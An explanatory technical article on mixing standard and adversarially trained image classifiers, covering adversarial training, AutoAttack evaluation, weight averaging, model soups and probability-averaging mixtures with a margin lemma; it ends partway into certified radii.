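# Mixing standard and adversarially trained classifiers to recover clean accuracy

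## What accuracy does a robust classifier lose, and how might a second model recover it?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Good classifiers make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can alter every pixel very slightly can make them fail on nearly any picture, usually without a person noticing the change. Researchers can train a network to withstand such alterations, but it then usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the robust network with one trained in the standard way.

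A *standard model*, written g, is a classifier trained only for accuracy on ordinary images, while a *robust model*, written h, is trained to keep its prediction under small adversarial changes. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated kind and size. An image that the model misclassifies before any attack counts as a failure on both measures, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

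### Scores, probabilities and margins

For each image a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits* z₁, …, z_K, and the prediction is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, which researchers treat as probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The *margin* is the probability of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. Suppose a classifier produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and horse. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "cat" with a margin of 0.42. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 doesn't change the prediction, but the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the margin rises to 0.75.

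Two classifiers can therefore agree on every image and still differ widely in confidence. This difference doesn't affect either model's own accuracy, but averaging their probabilities gives the more confident model more influence on the result.

### Attacks within a fixed radius

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example relative to an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. The adversarial example is another valid image, within a distance ε of x, that the classifier does not assign to c. The *threat model* is the rule for which changes the attacker may make, and ε is the *attack radius*.

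The most common threat model for images measures distance by the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the largest change to any single pixel value. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all the red, green and blue values at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This is the usual radius for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual radius is 4/255.

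To find a damaging change, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L, normally the cross-entropy −log p_c, which grows as the probability of the true class falls. PGD begins at a random point within the permitted distance of the image. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips back any value that has left the permitted range. Then it repeats:

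x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + a · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

θ is the network's weights, y the true class, a the step size and Π the clipping. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this to suggest that other attacks using only gradients would seldom do much better.

### Training against the attack

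*Adversarial training* puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. The trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, replaces each training image with its attacked version, and updates the weights as usual. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps. Their wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

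They explain the difficulty geometrically. A robust model needs a more complicated boundary than a standard one because it has to separate whole boxes drawn around the data points, not just the points themselves. Some of their smaller networks failed to learn such a boundary and predicted the same class for every image.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the exchange adjustable. They split a model's robust error into two parts: the images it simply gets wrong, and the images it gets right but which lie so close to its decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

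E[ CE(h(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(h(x), h(x′)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of x. D measures how much the predictions for x and x′ differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which a few projected-gradient steps approximately maximise. The second term only rewards the network for giving the same answer across the whole neighbourhood, and does not involve the correct label.

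The trade-off parameter β (1/λ in the original notation) sets how heavily training penalizes inconsistency. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, while robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. Each value of β requires a new training run.

They also give a toy example in which clean and robust accuracy conflict completely. Points lie on a line, and the class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes classifies every clean point correctly, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

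### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

A weak attack overstates a model's robust accuracy, and PGD alone often gave figures that were too high. Croce and Hein traced this partly to the fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When the probability of the true class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A model can reach that state merely by having large logits, as the doubled scores in the example above suggest, without being any more robust.

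Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second is the same except that its loss divides one difference of logits by another, so that scale cancels out. In the three-class example, if "cat" is the correct class, the basic form of this loss is −0.5 both before and after doubling. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the model's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

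Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 published models that give the same output each time for the same image. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. A TRADES network with β = 6, which later work on mixing reuses, had a robust accuracy of 53.08% and a clean accuracy of 84.92%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. A defence can still obscure the gradients that three of AutoAttack's parts depend on (*gradient masking*), so a mixture also needs testing with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with full knowledge of how it works.

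### How large the gap is

Research on mixing starts from much stronger networks than these early ones. For each of three datasets, *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) paired a highly accurate standard model with the most robust model then on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The table dates each network by the year of its paper.

| Dataset and attack radius | Standard model | Clean | AutoAttack | Robust model | Clean | AutoAttack |
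|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-152 (2020) | 98.50% | 0% | RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-152 (2020) | 91.38% | 0% | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt V2-L (2023) | 86.18% | 0% | Swin-L (2023) | 78.92% | 59.56% |

The robust classifier's clean accuracy is lower than the standard classifier's by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, 7 on ImageNet and 16 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training explains only part of this gap, because the standard ResNet-152 used for CIFAR also benefited from extra training data. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it from a network that others had trained on ImageNet-21k, a far larger dataset.

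A fairer comparison holds the architecture constant. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024, with standard baselines. Where a published accuracy exists for the same architecture, models made robust under the maximum norm trail by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 average covers only ten models. Bunzel also reports a 17.5-point gap for CIFAR-100, using related architectures where baselines were missing, but that figure is probably too high. For the leading WideResNet-70-16, the substitute baseline works out to 95.34%, the accuracy Bunzel lists for the substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier task.

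For the CIFAR-100 pair in the table, robust training itself may lower accuracy by well under 16 points. Bunzel lists a standard WideResNet-28-10, a smaller relative of the robust network, at 80.75%, only 5.5 points above the robust network. The rest of the gap would then come from the ResNet-152's larger training set and different design. A second model is attractive partly because it brings in gains from large-scale pre-training that, as Bai and colleagues note, may carry over less well to robust models.

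Researchers disagree on whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis that finds it inherent, but Bai and colleagues cite work arguing that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on the standard benchmarks.

The two models in each pair fail on different images. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so a 16.16-point difference in clean accuracy means that the standard model, g, is right and the robust model, h, is wrong on at least 1,616 of them. Under AutoAttack, g classifies none correctly. A combination must therefore rely on g for clean images and on h for attacked ones, even though the inputs aren't labeled as clean or attacked.

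### Four ways to combine two models

The most compact method averages the models' *weights*. Each weight of the new network is (1 − α) times the corresponding weight of g plus α times that of h, where the *mixing weight* α is the share given to the robust model. The result, a *model soup*, is a single network that takes no more compute to run than g or h and needs no further training once both are trained. Bai and colleagues note in *MixedNUTS* that such methods generally require the two models to have the same architecture and initialization. No pair in the table meets this requirement. In practice, weight averaging usually requires fine-tuning one model from the other, or both from a common starting model.

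Averaging the *outputs with a fixed weight* removes that restriction. Both networks process the image, and the mixture's probability for class i is

(1 − α) · p_i(g) + α · p_i(h)

Any two classifiers with the same list of classes can be mixed with essentially no retraining, since both stay frozen and the only thing left to choose is α, which a user can change at any time. Running two networks takes more computation, rising on CIFAR-100 from about 78 billion arithmetic operations per image for the robust model alone to about 108 billion for the pair. MixedNUTS also reshapes the robust model's logits before averaging. It is described as "training-free", but it does require fitting four numbers, including α, on a sample of images. Attacking 1,000 images for that purpose took about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet.

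A third approach keeps the same formula but lets α depend on the input. In adaptive smoothing, the method of Bai, Anderson and colleagues, a *mixing network* reads intermediate signals from both frozen models and produces a value of α for each image. The base models need no retraining, but the mixing network must be trained on clean images and on images attacked in several ways. Judging by the parameter counts in *MixedNUTS*, this network adds about 68 million parameters on CIFAR-100 to the roughly 500 million in the two base models.

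*Routing* restricts α to 0 or 1, so only one model determines the answer for each image. The *router* may be a simple rule, such as a threshold on one model's confidence, which requires choosing only the threshold. It may also be a trained network, which needs attacked examples just as a mixing network does. Routing can save computation if the router decides before both models have run. However, mistakes do more harm in routing than in averaging. If a router sends an attacked image to a standard model whose accuracy under attack is zero, the robust model cannot correct the answer, whereas in an average a confident robust model can still outweigh a standard model that has received too much weight.

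## Can the weights of a standard and a robust model be averaged?

With θ_g for all the weights of the standard model and θ_h for those of the robust model, a model soup has the weights

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_g + α · θ_h

The two models can be averaged only if they have the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart in the other model. This is rarely enough, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good sets of weights can be useless.

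A small network shows how averaging weights can fail. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. The first unit computes max(0, x₁), the second computes max(0, x₂), and the output is the first minus the second. Swapping the two units, together with their output weights of +1 and −1, doesn't change the function. But if we average the weights of the original and swapped networks, both output weights become zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Large networks have thousands of interchangeable units, and nothing makes two separate training runs put the same feature in the same unit.

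Starting both models from the same weights largely avoids mismatched units, because each unit begins with the same role in both models. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) state that model soups require this correspondence between parameters, and they obtain it by fine-tuning one network from the other.

The distance between the models also matters. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, compare a network with averaged weights to the average of the separate networks' outputs. They expand both in a Taylor series around one reference point, and the first-order terms cancel. For two models, with their average as the reference point, this leaves

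‖f(θ_α) − [(1 − α) f(θ_g) + α f(θ_h)]‖ ≤ (M/2) · α(1 − α) · ‖θ_g − θ_h‖²

f is the network's output for a given image, and M bounds how sharply that output curves as the weights change. For models that lie close together, averaging weights therefore does nearly the same as averaging outputs, at half the computing cost. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible discrepancy, and for distant models the bound guarantees nothing useful.

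### Between two independently trained models

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained two copies of ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, on ImageNet, one in the standard way and one adversarially. They then averaged the two models' weights, changing the mixing proportion in steps of 0.1. The attack was 40-step PGD at ε = 4/255.

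| Share of robust model (α) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.64% | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 43.25% | 0.14% |
| 0.3 | 1.72% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 1.38% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 1 | 76.88% | 56.19% |

The halfway model's accuracy is close to that of random guessing, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes. Even a 10% share of the standard model lowers the robust model's clean accuracy by 48 points, though the mixing was meant to raise it.

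A straight line is not the only route between two sets of weights. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a curved one between a standard and an adversarially trained VGG network on CIFAR-10:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ_g + 2t(1 − t) · θ_m + t² · θ_h

With the two ends fixed, training adjusts only the middle point θ_m to keep the average loss on clean images low along the curve. Zhao and colleagues then attacked nine evenly spaced models on the curve with 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The loss on clean images had no barrier between the two ends, but the loss on attacked images peaked between them.

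They read the hill as geometrical evidence that robustness always involves a trade-off. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the curve was trained without attacked images. The same hill also appeared between two adversarially trained networks. When Zhao and colleagues trained curves on attacked images instead, they could join two robust models, or two standard ones, by a robust path. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) similarly reports that an ordinary path between networks trained against two different kinds of attack was not robust to both, and that including attacks in the path's training fixed this. A robust path may therefore exist, but finding it takes adversarial training, which averaging was supposed to avoid.

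### One network with two tokens

Rebuffi and colleagues avoided the problem by not training two separate models. Their method relies on the *classification token* of a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts a picture into patches (196 for ViT-B16), turns each patch into a vector called a token, and processes all the tokens together. The classification token is an extra token that doesn't come from the picture and starts as a list of 768 learned numbers. In the version they used, the final classifier reads only the image tokens, so the classification token affects the answer only through its influence on them inside the network.

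They gave one network two classification tokens, φ_clean and φ_adv, and made it share everything else, ψ. Each training step has four parts:

1. The network processes a batch of clean images with φ_clean, which gives a clean loss.
2. A two-step PGD attack alters the same images so as to fool the network when it uses φ_adv.
3. The network processes the altered images with φ_adv, which gives an adversarial loss.
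4. The trainer adds the two losses with weights w and 1 − w, and updates ψ and both tokens.

In symbols, the training minimises

w · L(f(x; ψ, φ_clean), y) + (1 − w) · max over δ of L(f(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv), y)

The second token adds 768 parameters to the network's 86 million. With w = 0.5, the network reached 83.56% clean accuracy in *clean mode*, using φ_clean, but had almost no robustness (0.01%). In *robust mode*, using φ_adv, it had 77.69% clean accuracy and 49.87% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 4/255. A network trained on the same two losses without any separate parameters had 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why such a small change matters so much. Larger sets of separate parameters, such as two versions of every normalization layer, gave nearly the same results.

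A user of this network still has to choose a mode without knowing whether an image has been attacked. Averaging the two tokens removes the choice:

φ_α = (1 − α) · φ_clean + α · φ_adv

Averaging the two modes produces a model soup in which only 768 weights vary, because the modes share all the others. Rebuffi and colleagues call it an *adversarial model soup*. As α increases, robust accuracy rises smoothly and clean accuracy falls, without the collapse seen when independent networks are averaged.

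They used a second network, trained with w = 0.4 and slightly better in both modes, to compare averaging its tokens with averaging the probabilities from its two modes. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was as follows.

| α | Tokens averaged | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.76% | 83.76% |
| 0.1 | 83.69% | 83.73% |
| 0.3 | 83.05% | 83.62% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 83.24% |
| 0.7 | 79.74% | 82.15% |
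| 0.9 | 78.63% | 79.97% |
| 1 | 78.25% | 78.25% |

Higher clean accuracy at the same α doesn't show which method is better, because robust accuracy may also differ. Rebuffi and colleagues plotted clean against robust accuracy for both methods, and averaging the probabilities gave the better curve. But averaging the probabilities takes two passes through the network per image, while the soup takes one.

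The table doesn't show that the robust end of this curve is less robust than ordinary adversarial training. In robust mode, the second network had 52.19% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 56.19% for the ordinary adversarially trained ViT-B16, though its clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher. A stronger test, which combined AutoAttack with an attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn, lowered the two robust accuracies to 49.55% and 54.15%. Someone who wants the most robust network would therefore not choose a point on this curve. At the clean end, training on both losses beat standard training by 1.1 points. That gain comes from the training, which uses attacked images as data augmentation, and not from averaging.

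### Fine-tuning away from a robust model

Training one network with two tokens requires starting from scratch. Croce and colleagues found a way to get two compatible sets of weights with less compute. They took a ViT-B16 that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and continued training a copy on clean images for a third of an epoch, one epoch or three epochs, at a tenth of the original learning rate. They then interpolated between the weights of the original and the copy.

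The result was a continuous curve from the robust model to the more accurate copy. Longer fine-tuning generally produced better soups. Croce and colleagues plotted this curve but gave no table of values. They measured robust accuracy on 5,000 validation images with 40 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack.

The order of training matters. Croce and colleagues say that short fine-tuning does not work well when it starts from a standard model, though they give no figures. This is likely because a robust network already has features useful for clean images, which brief fine-tuning can use, while a standard network has to learn robust features almost from scratch.

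This restriction removes much of the benefit of a second model. The standard models in Bai and colleagues' pairs had the advantage of a different architecture or a larger training set, and fine-tuning a robust model for an epoch can provide neither. The "standard" model in the soup is only a robust model that has regained some clean accuracy.

### CLIP and its adversarially fine-tuned copies

For CLIP, a widely used model, the large-scale standard training comes first. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can therefore handle sets of classes it wasn't specifically trained on, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification.

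Small perturbations fool CLIP as easily as they fool other standard models. In 2022, Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images and uses the text vectors as the targets. Because TeCoA starts from CLIP's weights, interpolating between the two models is an obvious thing to try. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) recounts that an earlier method, WiSE-FT, had shown that interpolating between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version can improve robustness to distribution shift. Distribution shift here means natural changes in the kind of picture, such as sketches in place of photographs, rather than attacks.

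Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, included interpolation as a baseline for their method, PMG-AFT, which uses the standard model during training rather than afterwards. While a copy of CLIP learns to classify attacked images, one extra loss term penalises it for departing from the original CLIP's predictions on those images, and another keeps its answers on clean and attacked images similar. They fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, then tested on that and 15 other datasets at ε = 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet radius, and averaged the results over all 16.

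| Model | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71% | 31.95% | 17.91% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that PMG-AFT beat the interpolated model on both clean and robust accuracy. Their plot of the two shows one point per method, so it doesn't trace the full range of α, and their AutoAttack results don't include the interpolated model. That omission matters because 10-step PGD was far too weak a test here. CLIP's robust accuracy was ten times as high under PGD as under AutoAttack.

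Their measurements also suggest why interpolation could recover clean accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP on clean TinyImageNet images lowered average clean accuracy from 59.98% to 54.76%, so about 5 of the 13 points that TeCoA lost may come from specialising on one small dataset rather than from becoming robust. Moving the weights back towards CLIP can undo some of that specialisation. But adversarial fine-tuning also moved the weights further from CLIP than clean fine-tuning did, and weight averaging is less reliable when the models are further apart.

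Later work on CLIP has continued to change the fine-tuning itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to attacked images on which the model has low confidence, and reports higher robust accuracy than PMG-AFT under AutoAttack. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) generates the training attacks from richer text descriptions, and reports gains across 16 datasets. Both methods start from the original CLIP, but neither relies on averaging its weights with the fine-tuned ones afterwards.

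### Does averaging improve the trade-off?

A soup improves on the trade-off only if it has higher clean accuracy than a single model trained for the same robustness. To test this, one would train several networks of one architecture for different balances between clean accuracy and robustness, for example with TRADES at several values of β, and compare them with the soups. Neither Rebuffi and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues made this comparison for soups of a standard and a robust model.

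Croce and colleagues did make this comparison for pairs of *robust* models, each trained against a different kind of attack. The attacks were limited by the maximum norm, the ℓ₂ norm (the Euclidean length of the change) or the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes). For similar kinds of attack, soups did about as well as networks trained on both. For the maximum norm and ℓ₁, the two most different, joint training did better. On CIFAR-10, the best soup of three such models withstood all three kinds of attack on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all of them at once. Clean and adversarial training also change a network in quite different ways, so joint training might beat a soup there too, but that is an extrapolation.

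In a few cases, averaging produced a better model than either end. A soup of a maximum-norm model and its ℓ₂ fine-tuned copy was more robust under the maximum norm than the original. Rebuffi and colleagues also found small gains slightly past the ends of their token curve. Setting α to −0.05 raised clean accuracy from 83.76% to 83.81%, and setting it to 1.05 raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.26%. These gains amount to about 25 and 35 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and each improves only one of the two accuracies.

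On this evidence, averaging the weights of finished models changes the balance between clean accuracy and robustness but doesn't improve the trade-off. The practical benefit is that one or two trained networks provide a range of balances, unlike with TRADES. The shape of the trade-off curve is less certain than it looks in the plots, because the intermediate soups were tested with 40-step PGD or AutoPGD rather than the full AutoAttack.

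### Averaging during training

*Generalist++* averages a standard and a robust network while both are still learning. Two *base learners* with the same architecture train side by side, one on clean images and one on attacked images. A third set of weights, the *global learner* θ̄, follows a running average of the two:

θ̄ ← 0.999 · θ̄ + 0.001 · [(1 − α) · θ_g + α · θ_h]

On CIFAR, the base learners train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, both restart from the global learner's weights every five epochs and specialise again. These restarts keep the two networks close together, as the Taylor bound requires for averaging to be safe. Restarting every epoch gave the base learners too little time to specialise, while restarting every seven epochs slightly reduced performance. Only the global learner is kept at the end, so the final classifier is a single network of normal size.

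Wang, Mo and colleagues tested the result with AutoAttack at the usual radii. On CIFAR-10, their wide residual network reached 91.03% clean and 52.91% robust accuracy, compared with 87.32% and 46.11% for ordinary adversarial training. The closest comparison, a single network trained on the average of the clean and adversarial losses, reached 89.27% and 44.81%. The TRADES network with β = 6 that Croce and Hein tested was about as robust as Wang, Mo and colleagues' network, at 53.08%, but its clean accuracy was six points lower. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%.

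Here clean and robust accuracy rise together, which none of the soups of finished standard and robust models achieved. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from combining a standard learner with a robust one, because the global learner is also an average over time. Wang, Mo and colleagues cite findings that averaging a network's weights over the course of training improves both accuracies. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, interpolated between successive epochs of a single adversarial training run, with no standard model involved, and reported that this improved robustness.

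## What happens when the two models' outputs are averaged with a fixed weight?

Averaging two networks' outputs avoids having to match up their weights. The method developed from *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's outputs over them.

### From nearest neighbours to a robust network

Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, identified two limits of randomized smoothing. Noise centred on zero leaves a linear classifier unchanged, because averaging a linear function over such noise gives its value at the original image. As the noise grows, any classifier also tends towards giving the same answer for every image, which makes it immune to attack but useless. They therefore replaced the zero-centred noise with a shift of each image towards its correct class.

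Take two classes, +1 and −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of a single score g(x). If the score is linear with slope a, shifting the image by m changes the score by a · m. The best shift of size γ or less changes it by γ‖a‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the *dual norm*. For shifts measured by the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the slope's components. In a neural network the gradient takes the place of the slope, and the adjusted score is

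g(x) + γ · y(x) · ‖∇g(x)‖∗

Here y(x) is the correct class, which is unknown for a new image. Anderson and Sojoudi substituted the class of the nearest image in a stored set of training examples. They call it a *direction oracle* because it determines only the direction in which the score moves. If the gradient has components 3 and −4 and γ is 0.1, the score moves by 0.7. An image with a score of −0.3 then ends up at 0.4 if its nearest stored neighbour belongs to class +1, and at −1.0 otherwise.

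Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by separating eights from all other digits with only ten stored images. As γ grew, accuracy on clean and attacked images approached that of the nearest-neighbour classifier, while strong Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of ordinary smoothing to 50%, the level of guessing. The test was lenient because the attacks targeted the original network and not the adjusted one, which they note may explain part of the robustness. They suggested extending the method to more than two classes and to other kinds of oracle, including a neural network.

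Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, took up both suggestions. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour classifier gets only about 35% of clean images right, whereas an adversarially trained residual network gets about 50% right even under attack. They therefore made the robust network h the oracle and adjusted the score of each class i separately:

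[g_i(x) + γ · R_i(x) · h_i(x)] / [1 + γ · R_i(x)]

The denominator keeps a class from being predicted just because its gradient is large. R_i(x) controls how much extra weight h receives on a given image. In the two-class method, this term was the size of g's gradient, on the reasoning that an attacker can easily change a score that varies steeply near the image.

Bai and colleagues compared four choices of R_i: the gradient of each class's score, the gradient of g's highest score, the ratio of g's gradient to h's, and the constant 1. The constant gave the best combination of clean and attacked accuracy for all three model pairs they tried. They suspect that the gradient at a single point gives too little information about the surrounding region. An attacker can search that region for a point where g is wrong but its gradient is small, and the gradient-based formula would give g more weight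 there.

### Probabilities or logits

With R_i fixed at 1, only one number remains to choose. Writing α for γ/(1 + γ) gives the fixed-weight mixture:

score_i(x) = log[(1 − α) · softmax(g(x))_i + α · softmax(h(x))_i]

The logarithm does not change the order of the classes, so it does not affect the prediction. It is included so that the mixture can be tested with attack programs, which take logits as input and apply the softmax themselves. If they were given probabilities, they would apply a second softmax, which can mask the gradients. Applying the softmax to the scores above returns exactly the averaged probabilities.

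One could also average the logits directly, but logits, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a cat so that g's logits for cat, dog and horse are 0, 30 and 0. The robust model's logits are 4, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. With α = 0.8, the two averages are as follows.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
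| Logits averaged | 3.2 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Probabilities averaged | 0.749 | 0.237 | 0.014 |

When the logits are averaged, one large logit from the standard model g can outweigh a confident robust model with four times its weight. Raising the robust model's weight α doesn't rule this out, because a larger logit can make up for g's smaller weight. When the probabilities are averaged, the attacker can do almost no more damage through g, because g already gives "dog" a probability of almost exactly 1. With a weight of 0.2, g can add at most 0.2 to that class's average.

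In experiments that included both maximum-norm and ℓ₂ attacks, averaging probabilities gave a better trade-off than averaging logits for all three model pairs, which supports this reasoning.

### How large a margin the robust model needs

Because g's contribution has a ceiling, a sufficiently confident h can always outweigh it. Bai and colleagues turned this into a lemma. Let y be the class that h predicts for the image x, and write p_i(g) and p_i(h) for the two models' probabilities for class i. Suppose that α is at least 1/2, and that everywhere within the attack radius h's probability for y exceeds its probability for every other class by at least

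(1 − α) / α

The mixture then predicts y everywhere within that radius, whatever g does.

The proof compares y with any other class i at any permitted alteration of x. The mixture's probability for y minus its probability for i is

(1 − α) · [p_y(g) − p_i(g)] + α · [p_y(h) − p_i(h)]

The first bracket is at least −1, its value when g gives y a probability of 0 and i a probability of 1. The second is at least (1 − α)/α by assumption. The whole expression is therefore at least −(1 − α) + (1 − α) = 0, so class i cannot score higher than y. A tie is possible only if h's margin is exactly at the minimum, and any larger margin gives y the highest score.

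At α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose an attack makes g assign probability 1 to the runner-up, while h assigns 0.70 to the correct class and 0.25 to the runner-up, a margin of 0.45. The mixture then assigns 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 to the correct class and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40 to the runner-up, so its prediction is still correct. If h instead assigns 0.55 and 0.35 to the two classes, its margin is only 0.20. The mixture then assigns 0.44 to the correct class and 0.48 to the runner-up, so it is wrong even though h is right.

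The requirement falls quickly as the robust model's share grows.

| Mixing weight α | Margin h must keep |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The lemma is tight, meaning that no smaller margin would be enough without further assumptions. If h's margin drops below (1 − α)/α at even one permitted alteration, a standard model that is certain of the runner-up at that point will change the mixture's answer. A particular g may be less harmful, because the attacker needs one alteration that both misleads g strongly and lowers h's margin, and these may require different changes to the image.

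Below α = 1/2, the required margin exceeds 1, which no set of probabilities can reach. At α = 0.4, for example, a fully certain h contributes 0.4 to the correct class, while a misled g can contribute 0.6 to a wrong one. Even at exactly 1/2, h would need to assign probability 1 to the correct class, which a softmax of finite logits never does. A mixture with α below 1/2 may still withstand some attacks, but only if g also withstands them to some degree, which the lemma does not assume.

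The lemma applies whether or not h's prediction is correct. If h misclassifies a clean image by a large enough margin, the mixture makes the same mistake whatever g predicts. The benefit of mixing therefore depends on h being less confident when it is wrong.

The condition must also hold at every point within the attack radius, and nobody can check all of those points for an ordinary adversarially trained network. An attack such as PGD finds points where the margin is low, but not necessarily where it is lowest. For such networks, the lemma explains why mixing can work but doesn't prove that it works for a given image.

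### From margins to certified radii

For some robust models, a proof can establish the margin. A *certified radius* is a perturbation size within which the prediction provably cannot change. Bai and colleagues derived one for mixtures whose robust model is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning its outputs change at a limited rate as the image changes. If p_i(h) has Lipschitz constant L_i, a perturbation of size r changes it by at most L_i · r.

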